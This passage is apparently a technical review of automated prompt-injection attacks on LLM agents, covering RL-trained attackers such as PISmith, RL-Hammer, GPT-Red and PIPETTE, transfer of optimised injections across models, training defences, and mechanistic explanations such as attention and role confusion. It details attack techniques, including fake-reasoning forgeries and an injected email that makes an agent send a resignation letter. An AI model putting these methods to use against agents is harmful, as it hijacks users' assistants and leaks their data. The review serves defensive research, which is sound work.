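Plain GRPO tends to overfit to the first few successes. The policy repeats their wording until its candidates are nearly identical, and it stops exploring before it finds an injection that works widely. Entropy, which measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over possible next tokens, falls towards zero. PISmith adds a bonus for higher entropy, which is largest when few candidates succeed. It switches the bonus off whenever entropy is above a cap, because the policy would otherwise drift into random text.

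Plain GRPO also learns too little from a rare success. If one candidate in ten succeeds, the mean is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.3, so the success has an advantage of 3 and each failure about −0.33. The nine failures together pull as hard as the success. Yin and colleagues consider most of that pull wasted, because a failure shows one wording that doesn't work and gives little idea of what would. PISmith multiplies the advantage of each success by

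$$w(\bar{r}) = 1 + (w_{\max} - 1)\,\frac{\tau - \bar{r}}{\tau}$$

whenever the share of successes $\bar{r}$ is below a threshold $\tau$. With a maximum weight $w_{\max}$ of 5 and, for illustration, a threshold of 0.5, the weight for one success in ten is 4.2, and the advantage rises from 3 to 12.6. As successes become common, the weight returns to 1.

This weighting can't help a group with no successes, since every advantage is still zero. The policy has to find its first success by chance, and the entropy bonus keeps its attempts varied enough for that to happen. An ablation supports this explanation. On 13 sets of document tasks, with Meta-SecAlign-8B as the target, single attempts by the full method succeeded 87% of the time on average. Without the extra weight on successes the rate was 57%, without the entropy bonus it was 9%, and with plain GRPO it was 5%. The rate for RL-Hammer was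 48%.

On AgentDojo, Yin and colleagues trained the policy on Workspace tasks and tested it on all four domains:

| Target | Best template | PISmith, single attempt | PISmith, any of ten | AutoInject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 23% | 62% | 78% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 20% | 64% | 81% | 48% |
| GPT-5-nano | 2% | 24% | 38% | 11% |

The single-attempt column gives a fairer comparison with templates than AutoInject's results do, because PISmith searches during training and then gets one try, with the success rate averaged over ten attempts. However, the test includes the Workspace domain, on which the policy trained. AutoInject's figures come from its own paper, where the best templates performed almost the same on these three models as in PISmith's test, so the two set-ups are probably similar.

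Which method needs fewer attempts depends on how many cases the attacker wants to cover. According to *AutoDojo* (2026), PISmith's published schedule for AgentDojo uses 280 task pairs, with 16 candidates for each and ten passes, or 44,800 injections. AutoInject could need almost 247,000 runs to cover 949 pairs at 260 runs each. Someone testing a defence on a whole benchmark would do better with PISmith's approach, while an attacker with one target and one goal could stop after 260 runs of AutoInject.

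Larger training budgets appear to produce stronger attacks, as the working criteria for a principled attack require. When Yin and colleagues added training tasks from another benchmark, the single-attempt success rate on GPT-5-nano rose from 24% to 52%. *AutoDojo* trained RL-Hammer and PISmith on a limited budget and then on their published schedules. Both improved against nearly every defence on GPT-4o-mini, and PISmith improved substantially. AutoDojo's own attack remained the strongest against eight defences.

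PISmith also beat RL-Hammer in a separate comparison by researchers at Waterloo, Zhejiang and KTH, which Zorz (2026) reports in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*. With Qwen3-4B as the target, PISmith broke 68.75% of 560 practice tasks and RL-Hammer broke 33.39%, though both tended to reuse a trick once it worked.

### Attackers that developers train

A company testing its own agent can give a trained attacker far more information than an outsider would have. Among the sources considered here, OpenAI's accounts of doing this are the most detailed. An early one, *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024), applies RL to both indirect prompt injection and jailbreaks. It finds that no single grader can judge every goal an attacker might have, a difficulty that AgentDojo's ready-made checks hide. OpenAI's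 *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* describes using more capable models to think up attackers' goals and judge whether attacks succeed.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker for the company's browser agent. While reasoning about an attack, the attacker model can send a candidate injection to a simulator, which runs the agent and returns the agent's actions and full written reasoning. The attacker can revise and retest the candidate several times before submitting a final version. Training then rewards or penalises the result. The method combines the feedback loop of the plain-text searches with updates to the attacker's weights.

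OpenAI regards its access to the agent's full reasoning, which it doesn't show outsiders, as an advantage over real attackers. It chose RL partly because the harmful tasks take many steps and success comes late, if at all. In its published example, the attacker plants an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asks the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent instead sends the chief executive a resignation letter. OpenAI reports that the attacker can steer the agent through tens or even hundreds of steps, and that it found strategies human testers had not. The post gives no success rates, so these claims are hard to compare with the academic results.

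OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (July 2026) describes an attacker that trains at the same time as a varied set of defending models. GPT-Red earns a reward for causing a valid failure, and the defenders earn one for resisting while completing their original task. Each scenario specifies what GPT-Red controls, such as part of a file or a banner on a web page, and what counts as success. As the defenders improve, old attacks stop earning rewards and GPT-Red has to find others. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues call this the largest documented training run for LLM safety, using compute comparable to some of OpenAI's largest RL runs.

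This arrangement may also make the attacker's reward less sparse, because the attacker should have early successes against defenders that start out weak. RL-Hammer gets a similar benefit from its weaker model, but that model stays weak. This argument appears in neither account of GPT-Red, and OpenAI hasn't published the reward formula or an ablation that would test the argument.

OpenAI tested GPT-Red on its own copy of a public prompt injection contest, with scenarios and goals not used in training. Against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and human testers in 13%. Nasr and colleagues had found the opposite, with human competitors collectively beating the automated search. But OpenAI doesn't state how many attempts GPT-Red or the humans had on each scenario, and a model that can try thousands of injections has an advantage when one success is enough.

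Two other tests are closer to ordinary use. In the first, GPT-Red attacked an agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It developed the attack using a description of the system and a simulated copy whose tool calls it could observe, then used it on the real machine. It achieved all three of its goals, which were to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, to order an item worth over $100 and offer it at the same price, and to cancel another customer's order. In the second test, GPT-Red and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had only prompted to attack, tried to steal data from OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, in ten new scenarios. GPT-Red succeeded in more of them and used fewer tokens. This comparison comes closest to isolating the effect of training, though ten scenarios is a small sample.

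OpenAI has used GPT-Red's attacks in training GPT-5.6 but keeps GPT-Red itself internal, so outsiders can't repeat these tests. Other developers have published some of their work on trained attackers in joint papers. Meta staff co-wrote the RL-Hammer paper. Nasr and colleagues, who include staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used GRPO to train an attacker that also reads the scores of its earlier attempts. Yin and colleagues complain that the code and some technical details of that attacker remain unpublished.

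## Whether attacks generalise

An injection that makes an assistant on Qwen3-4B email the attacker may fail when the user asks about something other than the guest list, or when the assistant runs on GPT-5. Even if a search produces thousands of working injections, they may all exploit the same weakness. An agent trained to resist them would then remain vulnerable to attacks that exploit other weaknesses.

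### New tasks

Hofer and colleagues optimised their universal attacks on 18 task pairs, combining three user tasks with two injection tasks in each of Workspace, Banking and Slack. They then tested the attacks on all 80 pairs, including new combinations from those three domains and 20 pairs from Travel, which they had left out of training.

On Qwen3-4B, universal TAP's success rate fell only slightly from the training pairs to Travel. It was about 42% on Travel, compared with 45.2% over all four domains. The 42% is inferred from the average Travel rate across Qwen3-4B and GPT-5, which was about 21%, with GPT-5 at 0%. Universal GCG's rate fell more steeply, probably because its strings depend more on the exact text around them.

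The searches against GPT-5 produced injections that did at least as well on new combinations within the training domains as on the training combinations, but never worked on Travel. Hofer and colleagues conclude that the search overfitted to the domains rather than to particular tasks. That is plausible, but the evidence is thin, since it comes from four injections, one per optimisation run, and GPT-5 resisted about 95% of attempts overall. Travel may also just be hard to attack, since a bare instruction almost never worked there even on Qwen3-4B. A universal search that included Travel pairs would show which explanation is right.

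The difference between the two models may be partly due to the kinds of injection that worked on each. Against Qwen3-4B, the search often succeeded with what Hofer and colleagues call coercive injections, which claim authority or declare the user's task over. These work whether the agent is booking a flight or paying a bill. GPT-5 tended to ignore them, but it followed injections that looked like a natural part of the user's task, such as the payment details on a bill. Injections that fit one kind of task this closely are less likely to fit another.

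Google DeepMind measures an attack's strength mainly by how well it generalises. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks that try to make Gemini send a user's private data to the attacker. Each scenario fixes the user's request, the tool and the type of secret, for example a passport number that the agent could leak by email. The earlier conversation and the secret vary across 2,000 synthetic examples. The search for an injection uses random batches of training examples, so that it can't tailor the injection to a few of them. The best injection is then tested on 500 unseen examples.

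Shi and colleagues tested three search methods against a version of Gemini 2.0 with no defences. In every scenario, at least one method found an injection that worked on over 70% of the unseen examples. They chose the best of up to 20 injections by its score on those same examples, which probably inflates the rate by a few percentage points at most.

This test is easier than Travel because the user always makes the same request, but it is still realistic. An attacker who emails thousands of people can expect many of them to ask an assistant to summarise their inbox, and Shi and colleagues worry most about attacks that take few resources to build and reach many users at once.

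One of their three methods adds random tokens to the end of an injection and keeps them if they raise the probability of the attacker's tool call. In preliminary tests, it was more efficient than GCG at producing injections that transferred across prompts, so they stopped testing GCG. This agrees with the earlier finding that random proposals did about as well as gradients.

### New models

Hofer and colleagues also took strings that GCG had optimised on Qwen3-4B and tried them, unchanged, on seven other models. They used 20 task pairs and only those injections that had worked at least once on Qwen3-4B:

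| Model | Single-task GCG | Universal GCG |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking version | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2% | under 2% |

This selection raised the rates on the source model far above GCG's usual 23% or 24%. Within the Qwen family, the strings kept much of their effect even on a model with almost 60 times as many parameters, but they nearly always failed on other companies' models. Size therefore seems to matter less than family. Models in a family often share a tokeniser, a chat template and much of their training data, but the experiment can't show which shared feature is responsible.

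Besides the optimised string, each injection states the attacker's goal in plain English. A larger Qwen model might sometimes obey that sentence alone, which could account for some of the success within the family. Testing the sentence without the string on the same pairs would show how much the string adds.

The universal strings did worse than the single-task ones on Qwen3-4B but better on all four other models with exact figures. On Qwen3-32B they kept about three-quarters of their original success rate, compared with two-fifths for the single-task strings. This may be because a string that has to work in many contexts can rely less on the quirks of any one context, and those quirks may also be specific to a model.

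Hofer and colleagues used only one source model. Optimising on several models at once, as Zou and colleagues did for jailbreaks, might help injections transfer between model families. The transfer test also covered only GCG's strings, so it doesn't show how well TAP's English injections would transfer. In a public competition, though, injections written by people also transferred poorly between Qwen and closed models.

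### AutoInject's transfer claims

Chen, Zhang and Tramèr are more optimistic, reporting that AutoInject's suffixes transfer across both tasks and model families. They trained suffixes against GPT-5-nano on the five Banking pairs where AutoInject worked best, then reused each suffix without changes. In one test, the attacker had a single goal across 16 Banking user tasks. The other test used eight pairs, two from each domain:

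| Target | One goal, 16 Banking tasks | Eight pairs, four domains |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano (source) | not reported | 10.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.0% | 48.3% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 7.9% | 20.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.7% | 55.8% |

Hofer and colleagues' GCG experiments started from a small, vulnerable model and attacked more robust ones, whereas AutoInject started from GPT-5-nano, which resists most injections. The other four models AutoInject attacked are all much easier to attack directly, which is why the suffixes could work better on GPT-4o-mini than on the model they came from. AutoInject tested transfer to another company's models only on the two Gemini models.

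AutoInject's handwritten template may also account for much of the transfer. Neither test includes the template without a suffix, and the version of the template that impersonates the user succeeds without one in about 23% of cases on both GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The choice of tasks also makes a large difference. Nearly every attempt against Gemini 2.5 Flash failed in the first test, but more than half succeeded in the second. With eight pairs, each pair counts for 12.5 percentage points. The attack was hardly stealthy in the second test either, since Gemini completed 6.7% of the user tasks under attack, compared with 50% without an attack.

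Chen, Zhang and Tramèr compare these suffixes with RL-Hammer, which writes a new injection for each pair and was trained on 114 Banking tasks. Against GPT-5-nano, RL-Hammer succeeded on 25% of the eight mixed pairs, more than AutoInject, but it succeeded only on the two Banking pairs and failed on all six from other domains. AutoInject did better on the other four models, although the difference on Gemini 2.0 Flash is reported as significant in the text but not in the table. The significance test compares repeated runs on the same eight pairs, so it can't establish that the advantage would hold on other tasks.

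AutoInject's searches repeatedly produced one family of suffixes, all containing a liturgical word. The most successful version worked on 70 of the 949 pairs on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 53 on GPT-4o-mini, but only two on GPT-5-nano. Chen, Zhang and Tramèr suspect that the suffixes came from examples in the prompt they gave to the attacker model. AutoInject trains afresh for every pair but starts from that prompt each time, so the suffixes may recur because of the prompt rather than because several models share a weakness.

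### More attacks, weaker agent

Repetition matters most when a developer uses the attacks for training. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an attacker that finds more working injections also provides better training material. It ran RL-Hammer and PISmith on 560 task pairs from AgentDyn, which extends AgentDojo with shopping, GitHub and daily-life tasks, and saved every injection that worked. It then trained agents to resist the saved injections.

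The final test used 40 AgentDojo pairs and three attacks that were not part of the agents' training. ChatInject is a static attack that imitates the markers in a chat template. The other two, TAP and the evolutionary search of Nasr et al., each had about 250 tries per pair. For each agent, He et al. report the result of the most successful attack.

On Qwen3-4B, PISmith found 7,132 working injections and RL-Hammer found 4,282. After reinforcement learning on these sets, the agent trained on PISmith's larger set gave way on 19 of the 40 pairs, and the agent trained on RL-Hammer's set on 11. The table shows the number of hijacked pairs for all the agents. "Imitation" means that the agent learned to copy the actions it takes when no injection is present, and the last column is for a third attacker, which He and colleagues designed:

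| Agent and training method | RL-Hammer's set | PISmith's set | PIPETTE's set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation | 6 | 8 | 2 |

PISmith's set produced the weaker agent in three of the four comparisons, but in two of those the gap was only one or two pairs. Even the gap of 19 to 11 is weak evidence, because chance would produce one at least that large about one time in ten if the two agents were equally vulnerable and the pairs independent. The pairs are also less varied than their number suggests, since all ten from Slack have the same injection task. He et al. chose pairs on which static attacks had already succeeded against an undefended Qwen3-4B, so the counts overstate how often an attack would succeed on the whole benchmark.

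Differences in ability may explain part of the gap, because a less capable agent is also less able to carry out an attacker's task. After reinforcement learning, Qwen3-4B completed 60.8% of ordinary user tasks when trained on PISmith's set and 54.6% when trained on RL-Hammer's. The problem is worse for Llama trained by imitation, whose utility fell from 40.2% to about 16% on both sets. Its low hijacking counts may largely reflect how seldom it finishes any task.

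PIPETTE's attacker collected the most injections on both models (8,299 and 2,112) and produced the most robust agent every time, so the results don't show that large training sets are harmful. On this evidence, the number of successful attacks predicts very little about their value for training.

### Grouping attacks by technique

RL-Hammer and PISmith both have ways of encouraging variety. PISmith's entropy bonus favours a wider spread of possible next tokens, and RL-Hammer can reward injections that differ from one another in their word sequences or embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning). He et al. argue that all of these measure the wrong thing.

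Suppose two injections both falsely claim that the assistant has already answered the question about the guest list, but one then asks it to email a stranger and the other to delete a file. The names, addresses and file numbers make the texts look different, but an agent that learned to distrust the false claim would resist both. An attack policy can also score well on a measure of textual difference without changing its technique. RL-Hammer's policy did so by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text at the front.

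PIPETTE therefore removes the details of the task first. A small language model reads each successful injection and describes how it draws the agent away from the user's request, leaving out what the attacker wants done. An embedding model converts each description into a vector. A method called dictionary learning then looks for 32 basic vectors that can be combined to rebuild all the descriptions:

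$$\min_{D,\,\Gamma} \; \frac{1}{2}\lVert X - D\Gamma \rVert_F^2 + \alpha \lVert \Gamma \rVert_{1,1}$$

The columns of $X$ are the descriptions, and the columns of $D$ are the basic vectors, each with length at most 1. $\Gamma$ holds the weight of each basic vector in each description. The first term measures the error in the rebuilt descriptions. The second sums the absolute values of the entries in $\Gamma$, which favours solutions where each description uses only a few basic vectors, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly. An injection can therefore count as a mixture of two techniques, whereas simple clustering would put it in one group.

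Finally, a language model labels each basic vector with the technique it represents. One technique is to pretend that the current task has finished and reset the agent's instructions, and another is to present the attacker's goal as an item on the agent's to-do list.

For a new injection, PIPETTE finds the five techniques that contribute most to its description and asks another language model how completely they explain it. The answer becomes an explainability score, $ES$, between 0 and 1. PIPETTE's attacker trains with GRPO like the other two, but receives an extra reward for new techniques:

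$$r_{\text{cov}} = s\,(1 - ES)$$

Here $s$ is 1 if the injection worked and 0 if it failed. A working injection with a score of 0.9 gets a reward of 0.1, because known techniques explain most of it, while one with a score of 0.2 gets 0.8. Nonsense gets no reward unless it hijacks the agent, even if it is hard to explain. He and colleagues rebuild the dictionary every 25 training steps and keep the descriptions from earlier rounds. If they used only recent attacks, the policy could stop using a trick for a while and later be rewarded for it again.

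They also used the score to check whether the older attackers had stopped finding new techniques. They built dictionaries from each attacker's successes at successive points in training and measured how well each dictionary explained ChatInject's injections, which none of the attackers had seen. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 and PISmith's stopped rising after the second dictionary, while PIPETTE's reached about 0.60.

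This fits the idea that the older attackers produce repetitive attacks, but PIPETTE had an advantage because its attacker trained on the same kind of score. ChatInject is also a single family of attacks, and nobody has checked the grading model against human judgements. PIPETTE's success on the 40 pairs is better evidence, since two of the attacks there are searches that don't use the score. But He and colleagues say they haven't established that narrow coverage is the only cause of the difference between the agents. Their attacker also sampled 12 task pairs per training step, against four for the other two, so its set may have been more varied for that reason alone.

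Each of PIPETTE's dictionaries depends on the attacks used to build it, so they don't give researchers a common way to measure variety. *AutoPI* (2026), which guides its search with a taxonomy of techniques, finds the same gap in earlier methods, some of which reward new techniques but none of which provides a fixed list for comparing attackers, benchmarks and defences.

### Saved attacks and attacks made during training

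Several developers, including those of Meta-SecAlign, have trained models on injections made from templates or designed by hand. Shi and colleagues warn that handmade attacks cover too little, so a model may fail against unseen attacks even in a scenario it trained on. Google instead generated much of its data through linear generation, in which a language model takes injections that have already worked and adapts them to new scenarios. The search methods each produce a handful of successful injections, while linear generation can produce thousands in the same number of steps. Google included such injections in the training data for Gemini 2.5.

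Shi and colleagues report that training on attacks can make a model more robust without noticeably harming its other abilities, if developers take enough care. In the first experiments by He and colleagues, which used simpler training, every agent lost some utility. Shi and colleagues also say that training can't be enough by itself, because nobody can list all possible attacks.

They describe the generated injections as diverse in writing style and scenario, but thousands of them could still rely on a few techniques, because every injection from linear generation descends from an earlier success. Google may have changed its approach since then. According to *AutoPI*, the attack pipeline for Gemini 4 rewards new manipulation techniques, but Google hasn't published a list of techniques or any coverage figures.

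Even with a varied set of attacks, the training method has to keep the agent useful. An agent that stops work whenever it sees something suspicious will resist injections, but it will leave the user's task unfinished. PIPETTE's method first teaches the agent to check, in its written reasoning, whether the latest tool result contains instructions, and then whether each planned tool call serves a goal that the user authorised.

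The method also rewards each token separately. During training, the developers know which text is the injection, so they can calculate how probable each token of the agent's response would be if the agent were told to ignore that text and if it were told to obey it. The token's reward includes the logarithm of the first probability divided by the second. If the first token of a call to the email tool has a probability of 0.02 when the agent is told to ignore the injection and 0.6 when it is told to obey, the logarithm is about −3.4, and training discourages that token. Tokens that help with the user's task score higher, even in a run that ends badly.

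With this training, Qwen3-4B completed 65.0% of ordinary user tasks, slightly more than the 61.9% it managed before. He and colleagues then compared other hardened agents with earlier trained defences. The static column below is an average over five fixed attacks on 420 AgentDojo pairs. The search column is the share of the 40 hard pairs on which the evolutionary search succeeded at least once:

| Agent | Static attacks | Evolutionary search |
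|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, no defence | 13.5% | 17.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Meta-SecAlign | 0.8% | 12.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PIPETTE | 0.4% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, no defence | 17.7% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, SecOPD | 0.5% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, PIPETTE | 0.5% | 5.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, as released | 47.3% | 92.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, PIPETTE | 2.2% | 10.0% |

SecOPD trains an agent to act as it would have done without the injection. SecOPD, PIPETTE and Meta-SecAlign all reduce the success rate of static attacks to under 1%, so these attacks can't distinguish the three defences. The search separates them clearly on Qwen3.6-27B. On Llama-3.1-8B, the gap between PIPETTE and Meta-SecAlign is only four pairs, but the search succeeded on only seven pairs even against the undefended model.

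A stronger search would probably break more of PIPETTE's agents. The attacker model had only 4 billion parameters, and TAP's results on Qwen3-4B showed that a better attacker can make a large difference. He et al. also ran the searches with their public prompts, which don't mention the two checks. An attacker who knew about the checks could present the injected action as a necessary part of the user's task, as the successful injections against GPT-5 did.

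PIPETTE still trains its agents on a saved set of attacks. Its attacker learns against the original model, whose weights stay fixed, and the agent then trains on the resulting attacks. A saved set can't contain attacks on weaknesses that appear only after the agent has changed. Mądry and colleagues, working with image classifiers, recomputed each attack against the classifier's current weights throughout training. Google's process falls between these approaches, since it attacks successive versions of Gemini and can use successful attacks to train a later version.

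Recomputing attacks takes much more compute for agents than for image classifiers. He and colleagues estimate that running both searches on all 420 AgentDojo pairs could take up to 209,160 agent runs for a single defence, which rules out repeating them throughout training. A trained attacker needs less compute because it can write an injection for a new task without a fresh search. But He and colleagues expect that an attacker starting again from the original model might succeed too rarely against a hardened agent to learn anything. RL-Hammer and PISmith face the same sparse-reward problem. He and colleagues leave further rounds to future work. OpenAI's GPT-Red, which trains alongside its defenders, may avoid this problem.

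## Explaining why injections work

Developers who train agents on saved attacks have to guess which attacks are worth saving, and they would guess less if they knew why injections work. An explanation would also meet the fourth criterion for a principled attack if it predicted which of two untested injections would succeed. Researchers have looked for the cause in how models process instructions found in data, allocate attention, and identify the speaker.

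### Instructions and data

Many researchers blame the lack of any separation between instructions and data. Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, turned this idea into a number. They treat a model as a function $g$ with two inputs, one for instructions and one for data. The model receives a task $s$, some data $d$ and a probe $x$, which is a short extra instruction. The separation score is

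$$\mathrm{sep}_p(g) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,d,x)\sim p}\;\mathcal{D}\big(g(s,\,x+d),\; g(s+x,\,d)\big)$$

The probe is in the data in the first term and among the instructions in the second. $\mathcal{D}$ measures how much the model's outputs differ between the two, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages this over cases drawn from a distribution $p$. A model that joined its two inputs would respond the same way to both and score zero.

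A model has too many possible outputs for anyone to compute this exactly, so Zverev and colleagues look for a single word, the witness, that appears if the model obeys the probe and almost never otherwise. In one case the task is to classify the sentiment of a text about a product launch, and the probe asks what a group of crows is called. If the reply contains "murder", the model answered the probe. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 probes when they are among its instructions, and still answers 60 of those 80 when they are in the data. It separated instructions from data in the other 20 cases, so its practical separation score is 20 out of 80, or 25%. Its utility, the share of probes it answers when they are among its instructions, is 80%.

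Zverev and colleagues ran 9,160 such cases on nine models. These are the results for four of them, before and after training to improve separation:

| Model | Separation | Utility | Separation, trained | Utility, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 13.3% | 84.8% | 97.0% | 69.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 30.8% | 86.0% | 98.4% | 51.6% |
| Llama-2-7B | 44.3% | 83.3% | 93.3% | 16.5% |
| Gemma-2B | 73.2% | 36.7% | 95.0% | 30.1% |

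More capable models tended to separate instructions from data less well than weaker models from the same family, perhaps because they are better at doing two tasks at once. Training fixed most of the separation problem but made the models worse at following legitimate instructions. Careful prompting raised GPT-4's separation score from 20.8% to 95.3% with no loss of utility, though GPT-4 had also generated much of the test data. These models all date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures don't describe current models.

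The score is an average over many probes, so it can rank models, but an attacker can't use it to choose between two injections. The probes are also unrelated to the user's task, whereas an agent that pays a bill has to take the amount and the account number from its data. Zverev and colleagues use the score to compare models and remedies but don't derive an attack from it.

### Attention

When a model produces a token, each of its attention heads spreads a fixed amount of weight over the earlier tokens. In *Attention Tracker*, Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024) found that an injection shifts weight in certain heads from the user's instruction to the injected one. They call this the distraction effect. Among several handwritten attacks on Llama-3-8B, those with higher success rates left less attention on the original instruction.

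They built a detector from this effect. To find the relevant heads, they took 30 random sentences, added a basic injection to each, and kept the heads whose attention to the instruction clearly fell. The detector then computes a focus score, which in their published code is

$$FS = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{(l,h)\in H}\frac{A^{l,h}(I)}{A^{l,h}(I)+A^{l,h}(D)}$$

$H$ is the set of chosen heads. $A^{l,h}(I)$ is the weight that head $h$ in layer $l$ gives to the user's instruction, measured from the last token of the input, and $A^{l,h}(D)$ is the weight it gives to the data. If a head gives 0.3 to the question about the guest list and 0.1 to the calendar entry, the instruction's share of the two weights is 0.75. If an injection reverses the weights, the share falls to 0.25. The detector raises an alarm when the average share over the heads in $H$ falls below a threshold.

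Hung and colleagues tested this on short, single-turn inputs. Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, repeated the test on agents. Their score is the chance that the detector rates a random attack as more suspicious than a random harmless input, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Averaged over five models, the detector scored 0.97 on a set of short prompts and 0.57 on the agent benchmark AgentDojo.

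The effect was often reversed on AgentDojo. In Qwen2-1.5B, about 42% of heads gave more of their attention to the user's task when an injection was present, and the detector's selection rule discards those heads. Kawasaki and Lee then trained a classifier that weights every head, including those the rule discards. It scored 0.94 after training on AgentDojo examples, but only 0.62 after training on the kind of artificial sentences that Hung and colleagues had used. Attention therefore seems to carry some trace of an injection, but the trace differs between datasets. The AgentDojo sample had only 51 inputs, and the classifier learned to detect whether an injection was present, which is easier than predicting whether the agent will obey it.

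Chen and colleagues compared successful and failed injections by measuring attention inside Qwen3.5-27B. They used 90 AgentDojo cases from IterInject, their plain-text search. The attacks had succeeded in 28 cases, partly succeeded in 30 and failed in 32. In layers 31 to 47, successful injections received substantially more attention than failed ones. Attention to an injection in those layers also rose as the search refined it, although the search had no access to attention values.

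This needn't contradict Kawasaki and Lee. A calendar entry is long, so an injection could draw attention away from the other event details without changing the share of attention on the user's question.

To test whether attention was a cause, Chen and colleagues blocked all attention to the injection in those middle layers, which reversed 9 of the 28 successes. Blocking it in earlier layers reversed 4, and in later layers 3. The middle layers had the largest effect, but only by five or six cases. The other 19 attacks still worked, possibly because information from the injection had already reached other tokens in the earlier layers.

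They also argue that attention works like a switch, with the agent complying once attention to the injection passes a threshold. The model was confident in both its successes and its failures, and uncertain in the partial cases, which suggests that the partial cases lie near the threshold. Chen and colleagues then added a constant to the attention scores for the injected text and counted how many cases changed:

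| Constant added | Failed cases that changed (of 32) | Partial cases that changed (of 30) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 7 | 2 |
| 5 | 8 | 7 |
| 10 | 15 | 12 |

If the partial cases were near a threshold, a small intervention should have changed them first. Instead, a smaller share of them changed at every setting. The experiment supports the claim that attention contributes to an injection's success in this model, but the evidence for a threshold is weak.

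Attackers have already used the attention explanation. *May I have your Attention?* (Pandya, Labunets et al., 2025) presents ASTRA, a white-box search whose loss falls as the model attends more to the attacker's instruction. ASTRA uses gradients to find the heads where a small change in attention most affects the target output, so attackers don't need to work out what each head does. Against SecAlign, a training defence on which GCG had almost always failed, ASTRA succeeded in 75% of cases on a Mistral model and 57% on Llama-3.

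Part of that gain comes from a larger budget. ASTRA could place up to 25 tokens before or after the instruction, whereas the defence's designers had allowed 20 after it. GCG also improved with more tokens, but Pandya and colleagues report that ASTRA still did better. Their attacker knows the model's full context and tries to make the model produce a chosen output, with no tool calls. *TopicAttack* (2025) uses the same idea in readable text, adding a passage designed to hold the model's attention on the injected instruction.

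### Who is speaking

A model could ignore the markers in its chat template and infer the source of a passage from how it is written. To measure this, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, wrapped the same passages of ordinary web text in the markers for five roles: system prompt, user, the model's own reasoning, its reply, and tool output. They trained a simple classifier to predict from the model's internal states which markers surrounded a token. Because the passages were identical across roles, the classifier could learn only how the markers affect those states.

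They next gave the classifier real user messages wrapped in tool markers. If the markers determined its output, it should have labelled these messages "tool". Instead, across four open models, it gave "user" an average probability of 76% to 88%, and "tool" never exceeded 20%. The models' internal states evidently represent text that sounds like a user in much the same way as text marked as a user's.

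Ye and colleagues then tested whether this confusion predicts success. They wrote 212 templates around one fixed command, to upload a private file, and hid them in web pages that an agent had to summarise. Some templates stated that the text came from the user, and others imitated the markers of a different model. For each of 1,000 attempts, they measured how strongly the model represented the command as the user's words before it produced any output, which they call Userness. The attack succeeded in 2% of attempts in the group with the lowest Userness and 70% in the group with the highest, and the success rate rose almost steadily in between.

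This is the closest anyone has come to meeting the fourth criterion. Userness is measured before the outcome, and the command is always the same. Templates that claim to speak for the user might be more persuasive for some other reason, but Userness still predicted success among those templates alone. But the result covers only one task and one command, and computing Userness requires the model's weights.

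Role confusion may also explain why the template that imitated a user message worked much better on GPT-4o than the other handwritten templates.

The theory also led to a new attack. If models recognise their own reasoning by its style, they should treat any passage in that style as their own reasoning, wherever it appears. Ye and colleagues had a language model write fake reasoning that justified the attacker's request, and added it to an injection on a web page. Ordinary injections succeeded in at most 2% of cases on every model except the small gpt-oss-20b, where they succeeded in 26%. With the fake reasoning, success rates rose to 56–70%. The attack needed no search and no access to the weights.

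Two follow-up tests used harmful requests typed by a chat user. The requests succeeded 60% of the time with absurd justifications and 63% with plausible ones. Rewriting the same argument in a different style cut the success rate from 61% to 10%. These results suggest that success depended mostly on style and very little on the argument, which role confusion predicts and a persuasion-based account would not.

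Userness can't be the whole explanation, because the ordinary injections also posed as commands from the user and most models ignored them. Ye and colleagues think models have memorised what common attacks look like and refuse those without identifying where the text came from. That would explain why an unfamiliar kind of forgery worked so much better.

An attacker with an open model could also use Userness as the score in a search, though Ye and colleagues don't try this. Userness gives a graded value for every failed injection, so it might ease the sparse-reward problem that trained attackers face.

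### Two kinds of successful injection

Any explanation also has to account for Hofer and colleagues' finding that TAP's coercive injections worked on Qwen3-4B but usually failed on GPT-5. These injections claimed authority or tried to cancel the user's task, and some posed as machine-readable data that the agent had to execute.

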